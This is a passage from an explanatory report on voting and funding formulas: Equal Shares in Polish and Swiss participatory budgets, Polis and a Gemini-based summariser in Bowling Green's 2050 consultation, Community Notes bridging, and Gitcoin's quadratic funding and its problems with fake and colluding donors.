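Świecie, a Polish municipality of 32,800 people, used Equal Shares in September 2023 to spend 1.07 million złoty. *Świecie 2023* reports that 2,553 people cast valid votes and 17 of 22 projects won. Pournaras and colleagues calculate that the greedy rule would have funded nine. Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have also used Equal Shares. In April 2025 the University of Warsaw reported that the Polish town of Pruszków had adopted it for its whole participatory budget of about 2.2 million złoty, after the surrounding county tried it.

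Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) also applied Equal Shares to ballots that cities had counted with the greedy rule, using votes from Pabulib, the public library that supplied the Toulouse data. They found that the results would have been considerably fairer. The University of Warsaw gives an example from Warsaw's 2021 vote. Supporters of cycling projects made up 39% of voters, and those projects received 46% of the money. Another 4.5% of voters wanted a new running track at a primary school, which was not funded although it would have cost 3.2% of the money. But according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, a 2024 study of Pabulib votes, Equal Shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects and fund a larger number of less popular ones.

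### The case for the greedy rule

There are several arguments against Equal Shares, although the University of Warsaw, where one of the rule's inventors works, writes that it is practically impossible to find any.

The greedy rule is simple enough that anyone with the vote totals and costs can check the result on paper, and residents whose projects lost can see which projects got more votes. Checking an Equal Shares result requires every ballot, because the result depends on who voted for what. In Wieliczka, a nature trail costing 100,000 złoty lost because its supporters had already spent 62,700 złoty on six more popular projects and had 93,900 left, 6,100 too little. A proposer might reasonably find it strange that the trail lost because its supporters also voted for other projects.

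Residents can still get clear reasons for the results of a complicated rule. In Wieliczka, they could read how much money each of several losing projects was short, and could download a technical report to check the calculation. Komitee Equal Shares, a variant used in Winterthur, gives participants receipts for their votes. But Aarau's staff found the rule far from easy to explain, and the city spent about 59,000 francs on outside support, publicity and events, twice what the projects had used by the end of 2024. Only part of that spending was due to the rule, since the city had never run such a process before and was also taking part in a research project.

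Supporters of the greedy rule can also argue that the projects with the most votes should win, and that a city worried about neglected districts can give each district its own budget, as Zurich did in 2021. District budgets help groups who live close together, but not those spread across the city, such as wheelchair users or parents of small children. Equal Shares would protect these groups without anyone having to define them beforehand.

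### Money left over

In its basic form, Equal Shares often leaves much of the budget unspent, because the share of someone who votes only for losing projects goes unused. According to *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*, the basic method spent 60–70% of the money in simulations with Warsaw's votes. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that the basic method spent an average of 32% across real votes.

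The standard remedy is to calculate the winners as if the budget were larger. The software raises every voter's share by one unit of currency, recalculates the winners, and repeats this until the result uses up the real budget or the next step would exceed it. In Wieliczka, this raised each voter's share from about 151 złoty to 313.

That makes the shares less equal than the name suggests. Half of Wieliczka's voters approved only one project. At 313 złoty each, voters had about 2.06 million złoty of imaginary money in total, and the winning projects used less than half of it. Some voters could spend twice their fair share, while 18% spent nothing. Świecie responded by requiring everyone to vote for at least three projects, as Aarau had. In the Warsaw simulations, more than 90% of the money was spent once voters chose at least eight projects.

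The top-up also explains the near miss of a project called "green lesson", which cost 50,000 złoty when its supporters had 49,998 left. Even with the other two złoty, the project would not have fitted, because less than 5,000 złoty of the real budget remained. The software almost certainly stopped at 313 because one more złoty per voter would have let this project in and exceeded the budget.

A city can also give the remaining money to the projects with the most votes, though this makes the result less fair. It can instead save the money for the next year or spend it on something flexible. Chicago used a flexible part of its budget to repair potholes. Each option favours different people, so a council that adopts Equal Shares still has to make a political decision about the remainder, and should make it before the votes come in.

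### Cheap projects

Equal Shares makes it harder for expensive projects to win. *Advice for project proposers* gives the rule of thumb that a project costing 10% of the budget needs votes from at least 10% of voters. In Aarau this probably influenced what people proposed as well as what won, since the average project on the ballot would have cost 14% of the budget, about half the average share in earlier votes elsewhere.

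In an extreme case, the rule can disappoint nearly everyone. Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and 100 voters, so each gets 1. The 97 sports fans want a hall that costs 99, and the three parents want a swing that costs 3. The parents get their swing. The fans have only 97 between them, which is all that remains of the budget, so they can't afford the hall and 97% of the town gets nothing. Researchers noticed this "Helenka paradox" in data from Zabrze in Poland, where Equal Shares would also have left 97% of voters without a project.

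Defenders of the rule can answer that most cheap winners cost little for the number of people who want them, and that the greedy rule favors expensive projects, since one that costs twenty times as much needs no more votes. To fix the extreme cases, a city could cap the cost of each project or use a variant, proposed in the paper that described the paradox, that lets supporters overspend their shares by a limited amount.

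Świecie added its own rule that a project was eligible only if its share of the votes was at least a third of its share of the budget. One project asked for 48.2% of the budget, so it needed 16.1% of the votes, but it got 14.7%. The rule excluded an expensive project with few supporters, but a third is no more natural a limit than a quarter, which would have let the project through.

### Optimisers

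The greedy rule can miss the highest total number of votes, because it never checks whether one expensive project is crowding out two cheap ones. In *Optimising participatory budget allocation*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2019) used two votes from Barcelona to test a program that instead picks the affordable set of proposals with the most votes in total.

Barcelona's method went down the ranking and stopped at the first proposal that didn't fit the budget, instead of skipping it. In the Eixample district, with €500,000, this method chose proposals with 3,000 of the 3,565 votes cast. The program raised the total to 3,199 by replacing one €112,000 cultural project that had 177 votes with three cheaper ones that had 376 together. In Gràcia, with €150,000, the program raised the total from 1,062 to 1,164.

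The Gràcia gain did not require an optimiser. The city's method stopped with €9,000 left because the next proposal cost €13,000, although the one after that cost €8,500 and had 102 votes. An ordinary greedy rule that skips proposals that exceed the remaining budget would have funded it and reached the same total of 1,164 votes. The researchers' largest gain was 1,098 extra votes, in a hypothetical Eixample vote with €300,000. By their figures for costs and votes, skipping would have recovered 998 of them.

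The program also takes no account of who casts the votes. In the example with ten voters, it would fund N1, N2 and N3, as the greedy rule does, and leave the south with nothing. Serramia and colleagues call the share of votes that go to winning projects "citizen satisfaction", but this share can be high even when one district loses every time.

Some of the same researchers added more criteria in CoGovern, a prototype they developed with activists and designers at a workshop in Madrid. Fernández-Martínez, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *CoDesigning Participatory Tools for a New Age*, describe how the program would weigh residents' support against the budget and against how well each proposal fits the authority's priorities. To stop authorities from picking favourites without giving reasons, the researchers require them to publish the criteria before anyone submits a proposal.

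But the authority also sets the priorities, and its staff enter each proposal's cost and how well it fits those priorities. Suppose the ten-voter town adds half a point to a project's votes for every point of fit, and a council officer gives S a 5 for fit and the northern projects 0. S then scores 6.5 to N3's 6 and replaces it. With a fit of 3, S would score 5.5 and lose. The published formula would be the same in both cases, so residents would need to be able to see and challenge the officer's scores as well as the weights.

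In 2025, participants in Winterthur's Kultur Komitee, which funds cultural projects with a foundation's support, voted with points and also met in small groups to judge proposals against goals they had defined together (Yang and Scheurer, *Komitee Equal Shares*, 2025). Software converted the votes and the groups' judgments into virtual money and ran a version of Equal Shares.

### Letting a language model write the rule

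Thach and colleagues use a language model one step earlier, to write new counting rules. Their system, LLMRule, starts with a set of rules written as computer code and scores each one on past votes. It then gives the better rules to the language model, asks for new ones based on them, and repeats the process many times. The city could apply the resulting formula like any other, without the model processing any ballots in the new election.

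The score is the total satisfaction a rule produces minus a penalty for unfairness. The researchers measure unfairness against a strict form of proportionality. If a group's share of the budget could pay for a set of projects that all its members approve, every member should be at least as satisfied as that set would have made them. In the ten-voter example, the four southerners could pay for S, so each is entitled to one project, and the six northerners could pay for N1 and N2, so each is entitled to two. Equal Shares gives both groups what they are entitled to, while the greedy rule gives the southerners nothing. Sometimes no result can satisfy every group's entitlement, so the researchers measure how close a rule comes.

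In tests on more than 600 real votes from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, the new rules generally produced more satisfaction than existing proportional rules and were about as fair. Since Equal Shares often leaves money unspent, part of that gain may come from spending more of the budget. The tests also reuse ballots that people cast under other rules, so they don't show how voters or proposers would respond to the new rules.

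A council could read the code, but it would have to explain to residents a formula that no person designed. Nearly half of Aarau's voters did not understand a human-designed formula even after it was explained to them. The researchers decided what counts as satisfaction, which definition of fairness to use and how heavily to penalise a rule that falls short of it. A larger penalty would steer the search towards different rules, and the residents whose ballots trained the system had no say in its size.

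## Bowling Green: ranking ideas by agreement across groups

Bridging favours ideas that win support across groups that usually disagree, whereas Equal Shares gives each group of voters control over part of a budget. In early 2025 Warren County in Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, used a platform built on bridging to ask people what the area should be like in 2050. A language model then sorted and summarised their answers.

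### A month of voting

The local chamber of commerce expects the county to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county, wanted residents' views on how to prepare but found public meetings a poor way to get them. *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, an August 2025 PBS NewsHour report by Woodruff and Carlson, quotes him as saying that 23 people turn up and 20 of them aren't happy. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offered him Sensemaker, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model to analyse large numbers of comments. InnoEngine, a local consultancy, ran the campaign, and people voted on Polis, a free platform best known for its use by Taiwan's government. Bowling Green had already tried Polis in 2018, when about 2,000 people took part, according to The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains the software.

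Voting ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025. *We Asked. You answered*, Polygraph's public report on the results, reports 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes per person. That is four times the figure for the median conversation among the 119 Polis conversations studied in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026). But there were 3,940 ideas, so the average participant voted on only 3% of them.

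The organisers invited adults who "live, work, play or stay" in the region, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, and let them take part anonymously. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes the turnout as equivalent to one in ten Bowling Green residents, but this compares participants from the whole county, and perhaps beyond, with the population of the city alone. Turnout was equivalent to about 5% of the county's population.

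Nobody knows how well that 5% represented the rest, because the organisers stored no demographic data. Pupils in the county's public schools speak more than 100 languages, and there is no record of how many of their parents voted. Residents under 18 could not vote, although someone who was 15 at the time will be 40 in 2050.

The online format helped some people. Laura Torres, a homeowner, told PBS that residents could answer before work or during lunch instead of attending a meeting. Daniel Tarnagda, who came from Burkina Faso and founded a charity for newcomers, said the survey made his community feel included. Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer, had given up on planning meetings but became involved again. However, three of the four residents in the PBS programme, including Tarnagda and Hunt, also sat on the volunteer groups that wrote the county's plan, so their experience may not be typical.

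### How Polis ranks statements

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software they developed works:

1. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's.
2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times.
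3. A statistical technique finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to draw a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together.
4. The software divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
5. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares together.

Suppose 1,000 people fall into a group of 700 and a group of 300, and everyone votes on two statements.

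| Statement | Agreement among the 700 | Agreement among the 300 | Total support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 72% | 0.27 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A has more total support, with 720 votes to 650, but B has the higher product. One more supporter in the smaller group would raise A's product seven times as much as one more in the larger group. Most real participants see only some of the statements, so the software adds one to a group's agreements and two to its total votes before dividing. A statement on which a group has not voted therefore gets 50% for that group, and a single vote cannot produce a score of 0% or 100%.

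The software also chooses which statement each person sees next. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) compares such algorithms to the rules of order in a parliament. In Polis, the chance that a statement appears depends on this weight:

*weight = (share agreeing × share not passing × (1 + how strongly it separates people) × bonus for new statements)²*

The bonus starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, the formula gives a statement that everyone supports 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposes, if both separate people equally well. An unpopular idea therefore has few chances to find supporters later. A software bug switched off this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026. The bug may have affected the last days of voting in Bowling Green.

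The organisers of a conversation have influence too. In Gelauff's sample, they typically wrote 23 statements before anyone voted. About half also hid participants' statements until a moderator approved them. Polis does not tell participants whether a moderator has accepted or rejected their statement. Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

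### What the county presented as common ground

Sensemaker sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarized them. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, this took minutes instead of days or weeks. The public report highlighted subjects that came up often, including sidewalks, grocery stores, flooding and traffic on Scottsville Road. StateScoop reports near-unanimous support for preserving historic buildings and for bringing in more medical specialists, so that patients would not have to travel to Nashville.

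The best-known result is that more than half the proposals had 80% agreement. Gorman attributes this to people judging ideas on their merits, because they did not know whether an idea came from a neighbour whose politics they disliked. That may be part of the reason, but Polis produces a lot of agreement in general. In Gelauff's sample, 82% of statements with at least ten votes had more support than opposition. People tend to propose things they expect others to like, and a proposal for a new park need not mention the tax that would pay for it.

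The 80% figure also measures total support, which bridging is meant to improve on. In the example with 1,000 people, a statement would reach 80% if all 700 in the larger group agreed but only 100 of the 300 in the smaller group did.

*Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a later analysis, came closer to bridging by using a "Consensus Index" that measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across groups of voters. It was prepared for the county's 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. It finds broad agreement on protecting farmland, building sewers before new housing, and creating better-paid jobs. Residents were united against more billboards along the motorway and reacted badly to branding the city as an "AI capital". They were divided on fluoride in drinking water and nuclear energy.

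### From the votes to a plan

The votes were advisory. Before the vote, the county had recruited about 100 volunteers, who worked in eight groups on subjects such as housing, tourism and public health. They read the results, combined them with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine merged these into nine priorities, guided by a six-person steering committee from the county, the city, the planning commission and the chamber of commerce. The county's governing body received the resulting plan, Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), on 30 April 2026.

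Several popular ideas reached the plan, including specialist medical care, historic preservation and development along the river. But the plan gives no vote figures for its nine priorities, so residents cannot tell which came from the public and which from the volunteers. Three of the priorities concern the region's image, attracting skilled workers and supporting start-ups. *Community Sentiment Analysis* calls walkability one of the clearest priorities in the data, with overwhelming support for more sidewalks. The plan promises shuttles for shift workers, connected greenways and more alternatives to driving, but does not mention sidewalks. It also suggests exploring an upscale amphitheatre, although residents had mixed reactions to large entertainment projects.

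The volunteers had good reason to use their judgement, because Polis was not designed to set priorities. A resident who agreed with both sidewalks and a convention centre had no way to say which should come first. Small and colleagues say that Polis performs less well when people need to rank options, and they recommend a different tool that asks people to choose between pairs of ideas.

WNKY reported in November 2025 that Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, had taken the exercise nationwide (*What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*). Warren County's plan recommends five-year cycles of work, each with similar public consultations.

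### Community Notes: the same idea with another formula

X also uses bridging to decide which Community Notes to show under misleading posts. Polis puts people into groups, while Community Notes gives each rater a position on a scale, which the software works out from how that person rated other notes. It then looks for the numbers that best explain all the ratings, using this formula:

*predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)*

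If people on one side like a note and people on the other dislike it, the software attributes the difference to the note's slant. The note's helpfulness score rises only with support that its slant cannot explain. X shows the note if that score is high enough.

In the Polis example, the 700 people can be placed at +1 and the 300 at −1, with the average rating set to 0.5 and leniency ignored. Statement A then gets a slant of 0.3 and a helpfulness of 0.1, because 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3. Statement B has no slant and a helpfulness of 0.15, so it wins again, but by less. If A had 100% and 35% support instead, it would beat B here by 0.175 to 0.15 but still lose on Polis's product, by 0.35 to 0.42, because multiplying penalizes lopsided support more than averaging does.

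Under this formula, a correction may also come late or never, because a note needs ratings from people with different positions. A false post can keep spreading in the meantime. If a misleading claim about a town's night bus reaches only the bus's opponents, the note may never get ratings from both sides. The real system makes cautious estimates when ratings are few, which protects against hasty corrections but adds to the delay.

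Organised raters can exploit bridging by voting as if they belonged to the other group. In the Polis example, suppose that 60 of A's supporters in the larger group vote like the smaller group on everything else. The software places them in the smaller group, where they agree with A and disagree with B. A's product rises to 0.37 and B's falls to 0.35, so 60 people out of 1,000 have reversed the result. This is harder than just voting for A, because the raters need to know how the smaller group votes and imitate it over many statements. But anonymous voting, as in Bowling Green, makes the deception difficult to detect. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations in his wider collection because of doubts about the integrity of the votes.

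### Bland ideas, urgent needs and the choice of divide

Using bridging means judging that agreement across a divide matters more than how many people support an idea or how much they care about it. This makes sense for a county looking for projects that will survive a change of government, but it is less suitable for deciding whose need is greatest.

Critics say the method rewards statements too vague to oppose. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it finds patterns in votes on isolated statements, without discussion among the voters. She reports that a Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no connection between the statements the software had grouped as consensus.

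Some of Bowling Green's results support the criticism. Residents broadly agreed on the need for affordable housing but had more mixed opinions on specific measures such as rent regulation. They liked bike lanes, but less so when these required large tax increases or took space from cars. A council that funded only what everyone agreed on could end up with goals but no specific measures to achieve them.

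However, opposing groups sometimes agree on specific proposals. When Taiwan used Polis to discuss Uber, participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both sides wanted drivers to have liability insurance, which a government can require by law. Polis also lists the statements that divide the groups most, so officials can see the disagreements if they look beyond the consensus ranking.

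A small group's urgent need is harder to protect. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people need an interpreter at the clinic. They are too few to form a group unless their votes differ sharply on many other statements. Even if all 20 agree, their statement's ranking depends on the other 980. Most of those may pass because the subject doesn't affect them, and each pass lowers the share who agree. Polis doesn't record how much a statement matters to someone. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them, which would help, although people could mark everything they support.

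In Bowling Green, 330 ideas were about entertainment venues and activities, and 32 were about integrating immigrants and refugees. The plan still includes a programme to help immigrants get their qualifications recognised and learn English. Two people from Tarnagda's charity were in the volunteer groups, which may have helped more than any score could. A minority with no one in those groups would have had to rely on the votes.

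The third objection is that the software determines which divide counts. In the Uber conversation, the two directions on the map captured 28% of the variation in people's votes, so most of their differences did not affect the grouping. The number of groups also matters, as the same votes on statements A and B show.

| How the software divides the 1,000 people | Product for A | Product for B | Winner |
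|---|---|---|---|
| The 700 and the 300 | 0.27 | 0.42 | B |
| The 700 split into two similar groups, and the 300 | 0.24 | 0.27 | B |
| The 700 split into three similar groups, and the 300 | 0.22 | 0.18 | A |
| Two groups of 500, each with the same mix of opinion on A and B | 0.52 | 0.42 | A |

In the last row, the groups differ over another issue, such as parking, so A's opponents are spread evenly between them and lose their extra protection.

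Gelauff shows that the number of groups is less certain than reports suggest. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. He does not claim his numbers are more correct. The software also starts its search at two groups, so it looks for a divide even among people who largely agree.

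Defenders can reply that the divide at least comes from how participants voted. If officials instead chose the groups in advance, by age, district or party, they would have more power over the result. Gelauff recommends that organisers reanalyse their data after voting ends and state their priorities openly. Organisers could also publish the rankings for two, three, four and five groups, and treat an idea as common ground only if it does well in all of them.

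### Choosing a set of statements

Many of these problems arise because each statement is scored separately. If a report has room for ten statements, the ten with the highest products may all appeal to the same people. Another approach chooses the ten together, so that any tenth of the participants who share a view have a statement they support. The 300 people in the example could then fill three of the ten places, whatever the other 700 thought. Wieliczka and Aarau applied the same proportionality to money.

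*Together, we'll build the BG of 2050*, a demonstration based on a separate Polis poll with 371 comments, lets readers try nine ways to choose a set of comments. One picks the most popular comments, another uses Equal Shares, and a third tries to ensure that as many people as possible approve of at least one comment in the set.

Sara Fish and colleagues go further in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), using a language model to write the statements as well. Suppose a city wants five statements to represent 100 people who have explained their views. The model drafts statements that different sets of people might share and predicts how strongly each person would endorse each one. The software picks the draft with the strongest predicted support among its top 20 supporters, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the other 80. A group of 20 with an unusual but shared view can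 therefore get its own statement, perhaps about the interpreter at the clinic. The result depends on the model predicting individual opinions well, and earlier experiments with simulated voters suggest this is difficult.

There is some evidence that people prefer representative sets. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) with a nationally representative sample, in which people felt better represented by a summary chosen with a social-choice method than by the one from Polis. But a representative set gives a council less guidance. It could include one statement calling for more apartments and another calling for none, leaving officials to choose. The method also requires data on who supports what, which is a problem when the average participant has judged 3% of the ideas.

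### What a machine-written summary may leave out

Few officials will read all 3,940 ideas, so the summary may influence them more than the votes do. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public opinion. In one part of the study, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs, and another 1,000 described how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought most people in the country disagreed with them.

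Every model's summaries scored lower on how well they captured the opinions of people who considered themselves a minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. The researchers then used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked opinions at random, the gap almost vanished. The gaps are small, and the model that did the scoring, which was trained on human ratings, agreed only moderately with people. But the minority consistently scored lower.

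The study also found that summaries stopped improving once the models had received about 100 opinions. A consultation with thousands of comments goes far beyond that. Sorting the ideas into subtopics first, as Sensemaker did, may help because each subtopic contains fewer ideas. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect. But *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models may neglect speakers in a debate because of when they speak. It distinguishes summaries that leave people out from those that misstate their views. Omissions are harder to spot because a reader would have to know what was missing.

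In the Bowling Green report, for example, Sensemaker placed 21 ideas under "LGBTQ+ support", as many as under racial equity and more than the 18 each under accessibility and economic empowerment. The AI-written paragraph on equity and inclusion mentions the other three subjects but not LGBTQ+ residents. The paragraph on healthcare includes addiction, with 11 ideas, but leaves out care for older people, with 12. The chart of subtopics shows both omitted subjects, but someone who reads only the highlights will miss them.

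Polygraph labels the AI-written passages and advises readers to verify conclusions before using them for decisions. The organisers also published all the ideas and votes, so a residents' group can check whether the summary left out its issue. Google Cloud says the software saved 28 days of work on average, and someone could spend part of that time comparing each paragraph with the ideas it summarises.

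## Gitcoin: matching donations by formula, and fake participants

Voting on Polis is free, but Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, asks supporters to give money and uses a formula to set how much a sponsor adds. It mostly funds open-source software (programs whose code anyone may use and change), along with some community projects. By 2025 its grants programme had channelled more than $60 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum focused Open-Source Funding Platform Gitcoin to Close Primary Software Dev Unit*. Because the formula rewards projects for having many donors, people have a reason to create fake ones.

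### Matching by square roots

Private giving tends to underfund things that benefit many people, since everyone can wait for someone else to pay. Voting gets around that, but it can't show that a few people care a great deal. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rule meant to avoid both problems. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) on which people run software and trade a cryptocurrency. The rule, now usually called quadratic funding, is:

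*project's total = (√first donation + √second donation + …)²*

A matching pool funded by a government or a philanthropist covers the difference between this total and the donations. The donations in each row below add up to €100.

| Who gives | Sum of square roots | Project's total | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people giving €1 each | 100 | €10,000 | €9,900 |
| 25 people giving €4 each | 50 | €2,500 | €2,400 |
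| One person giving €100 | 10 | €100 | €0 |
| One person giving €1 from each of 100 false accounts | 100 | €10,000 | €9,900 |

This formula was chosen over others that favour small donors because it leads self-interested donors to fund a project to the level an economist would want. If one of the 100 people in the top row gives an extra cent, the project's total rises by about a euro. A donor who thinks only of their own benefit therefore keeps giving until another euro for the project is worth just one cent to them. When all 100 have reached that point, another euro is worth 100 cents to the group, which is what it costs. The formula reaches this level without anyone having to ask people how much they value the project.

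The proof assumes that the organisers can tell participants apart, and that each participant decides alone, cares only about their own benefit and ignores what the match costs. Buterin and colleagues also assume that society has already distributed basic resources fairly. If it has not, the formula favours people with money to spare, although less than ordinary giving does. Someone who gives €100 counts ten times as much as someone who gives €1, instead of a hundred times.

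Gitcoin's matching pool was limited, usually to between $50,000 and $200,000 per funding round, so it scaled every match down to fit. Suppose the pool is €5,000. A night bus has 100 donors giving €1 each and a garden has 20 giving €5 each, so their full matches would be €9,900 and €1,900. Scaled to the pool, the bus gets €4,195 and the garden €805. If a fraudster then enters a bogus project with 100 false accounts giving €1 each, the bus gets €2,281, the garden €438 and the fraudster €2,281. The sponsor still spends €5,000, so the fraudster's match comes out of the honest projects' shares.

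In practice, matching pools ran out early. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found that Gitcoin's donors tended to spread small amounts over many projects, the pattern that makes the matching funds required by the formula grow fastest. Projects then competed for shares of a fixed sum, which departs from the theory.

### Fake donors

The rule's inventors acknowledged that the obvious way to exploit it is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. They calculated that someone posing as 20 donors would double their money even if the pool could afford only a tenth of the full match. They wrote that the scheme could not get started without a way to control such fraud, and they called for identity checks.

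Gitcoin's worst recorded case came in 2022. The *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that Gitcoin's fraud team flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors in one round and stopped their donations from affecting the match, which kept $879,000 from being misdirected. Many of these accounts belonged to people who hoped that the projects would later reward supporters with free cryptocurrency. Gitcoin allowed people to do this with one account, but using several was an offence, even for people who did not know the rule.

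A trained model flagged 9,358 accounts, fixed rules flagged 6,074 and human reviewers flagged 641. But when reviewers checked random samples of accounts, they estimated that only about 9,900 donors were fake. Even if all of those were among the flagged accounts, some 6,000 others were accounts that a person would have let through. Gitcoin partly blames a cut in human checks, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved it $10,000 to $15,000. It thought the errors were unlikely to have made a material difference to the results. That may be true of the totals, but thousands of people probably gave money without knowing that their support no longer counted.

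Stricter identity checks at the start would also drive away real donors. The fraud team's leader asks readers to imagine 100 would-be donors, 20 of them fake. If the site demands several proofs of identity, perhaps 20 people complete them all, another 20 complete some, and the rest give up. If it lets everyone in and looks for fakes afterwards, it might remove 15 accounts, two of them wrongly, and miss seven fakes. He prefers the second system because it leaves 85 participants with a say. The figures are invented, and he had an interest in the answer because he ran the team that looked for fakes. Still, a scheme meant to give weight to large numbers of people does fail in its purpose if only the patient and well documented get through.

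### Real people who give together

Collusion is harder to deal with because the donors are real. Buterin and colleagues hoped that greed would limit it. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and agree to split the proceeds. A member who secretly puts in nothing still collects a share and ends up $801 better off than by contributing, so the collusion should break down. That works only if members can't check on one another. Buterin and colleagues also acknowledge a paradox, which is that their rule is supposed to build communities but relies on participants not already having strong ties.

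Many of Gitcoin's donors had ties to one another. Pasquini found a significant amount of reciprocal backing, where two teams support each other's projects. The teams may be trading support or may admire each other's work, and the donation records look the same either way.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that even generosity can distort the formula's results. Suppose two families would use a garden and one would use a swing, but the swing family has fifty friends who donate out of kindness. The formula treats each friend as somebody who wants a swing, so more of the matching pool goes to the swing. In interviews with eight volunteers who had run Gitcoin rounds, six complained that the rule over-rewarded popular projects. One called it "a popularity contest", and another said that donors don't have time to read every description, so they pick the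 names they remember.

Gitcoin responded with a new formula that discounts donors who give alike. Software groups donors by their donation patterns and measures how similar any two are, and a project earns more when its donors have little in common. In a simplified version that treats each group as a single donor, if 100 people give €1 each and all belong to one group, the match falls from €9,900 to nothing. If they come from two groups of 50, it is €100, and from ten groups of ten, €900. The real formula uses degrees of similarity, so its discounts are smaller. Miller and colleagues, who designed it, report that 89% of Gitcoin's rounds used it after its introduction and that it distributed more than $4 million. Interviewees much preferred it for dividing money. There were only eight interviews, and Weyl helped to invent both the old formula and the new one, but the designers avoided interviewing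 Gitcoin's staff or anyone who might have gained from either formula.

The formula certainly makes crude fraud less profitable. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes a project called Crypto Babes Club with 207 donor accounts that were created at about the same time, gave similar amounts and gave to nothing else. These were almost certainly fakes. But Gitcoin adds that even if the donors weren't bots, "they'd still be really misaligned with the larger community", which is a different accusation from fraud. A tenants' association whose members give only to their own playground would show some of the same pattern without being fraudulent. Gitcoin acknowledges that the formula can be hard on new projects and on those with a narrow following, and advises against using it in tight-knit groups.

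### Who decides what collusion is

In 2022 the fraud team applied the rules and recommended changes to them. Stewards, the delegates of Gitcoin's community, approved the penalties when they ratified the results. Projects that the team excluded could appeal. Of about 42 appeals, the team upheld ten, rejected 22 and passed ten to the organisers of other rounds. It also listed questions it could not settle, such as whether a project may offer donors a special role in its chat group, and how to tell when a large community with good marketing is skewing the result.

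The formula now settles most of these questions without anybody making an accusation, which is less unpleasant but leaves losing projects with little to contest. Giveth, a donation platform, ran two rounds with Gitcoin in October 2025, and its *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) includes an example. Donors had to pass an identity score and give more than a dollar for their donation to count toward matching. Recon, a software project, came fifth in money raised and thirteenth in number of donors, but only twenty-eighth in matching funds. A co-founder, who had spent a lot of time promoting its appeal, asked why. Giveth replied that only nine donations, worth about $150, had been eligible for matching, and that four of those nine came from people who had given to nothing else.

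He thanked them for the explanation. As far as anyone has shown, Recon had only asked its supporters for money, as the rules invited it to. Giveth answered in public and gave everyone five days to object before paying out, which is more than a petition's organizers get when a feed ranks it low. But he could not defend his supporters' honesty, because nobody had accused them of being dishonest.

In the smaller of the two rounds, Giveth counted 328 donors, who gave $6,918 in total and so steered a pool of $100,000, about $14 for every dollar donated. Another 2025 round, on privacy, used encrypted votes instead, which helps against bribery because a buyer cannot check how the seller voted.

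In 2025 Gitcoin closed its software division but promised that its grants programme would continue, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division*. By the spring of 2026 it was ending the programme. *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026) announced a replacement with monthly campaigns devoted to "d/acc", Buterin's term for favouring technologies that protect people over those that threaten them. After some seven years of trying to use a formula to find out what a community values, Gitcoin was choosing the subject itself. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed curated entry and explicit criteria, with governance by an internal committee, a council of experts, or a mix of expert filtering and community votes. It argues that carrying on as a general programme "is not a neutral choice".

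### Deep Funding: models propose, a jury checks

Buterin has also sponsored Deep Funding, which relies on expert judgement instead of donor numbers. Ethereum depends on thousands of pieces of software, far more than any jury could assess, so AI models propose how to divide the credit among them and people check a sample. Gitcoin's *DeepFunding* puts his initial contribution at $250,000, of which $170,000 was for the projects.

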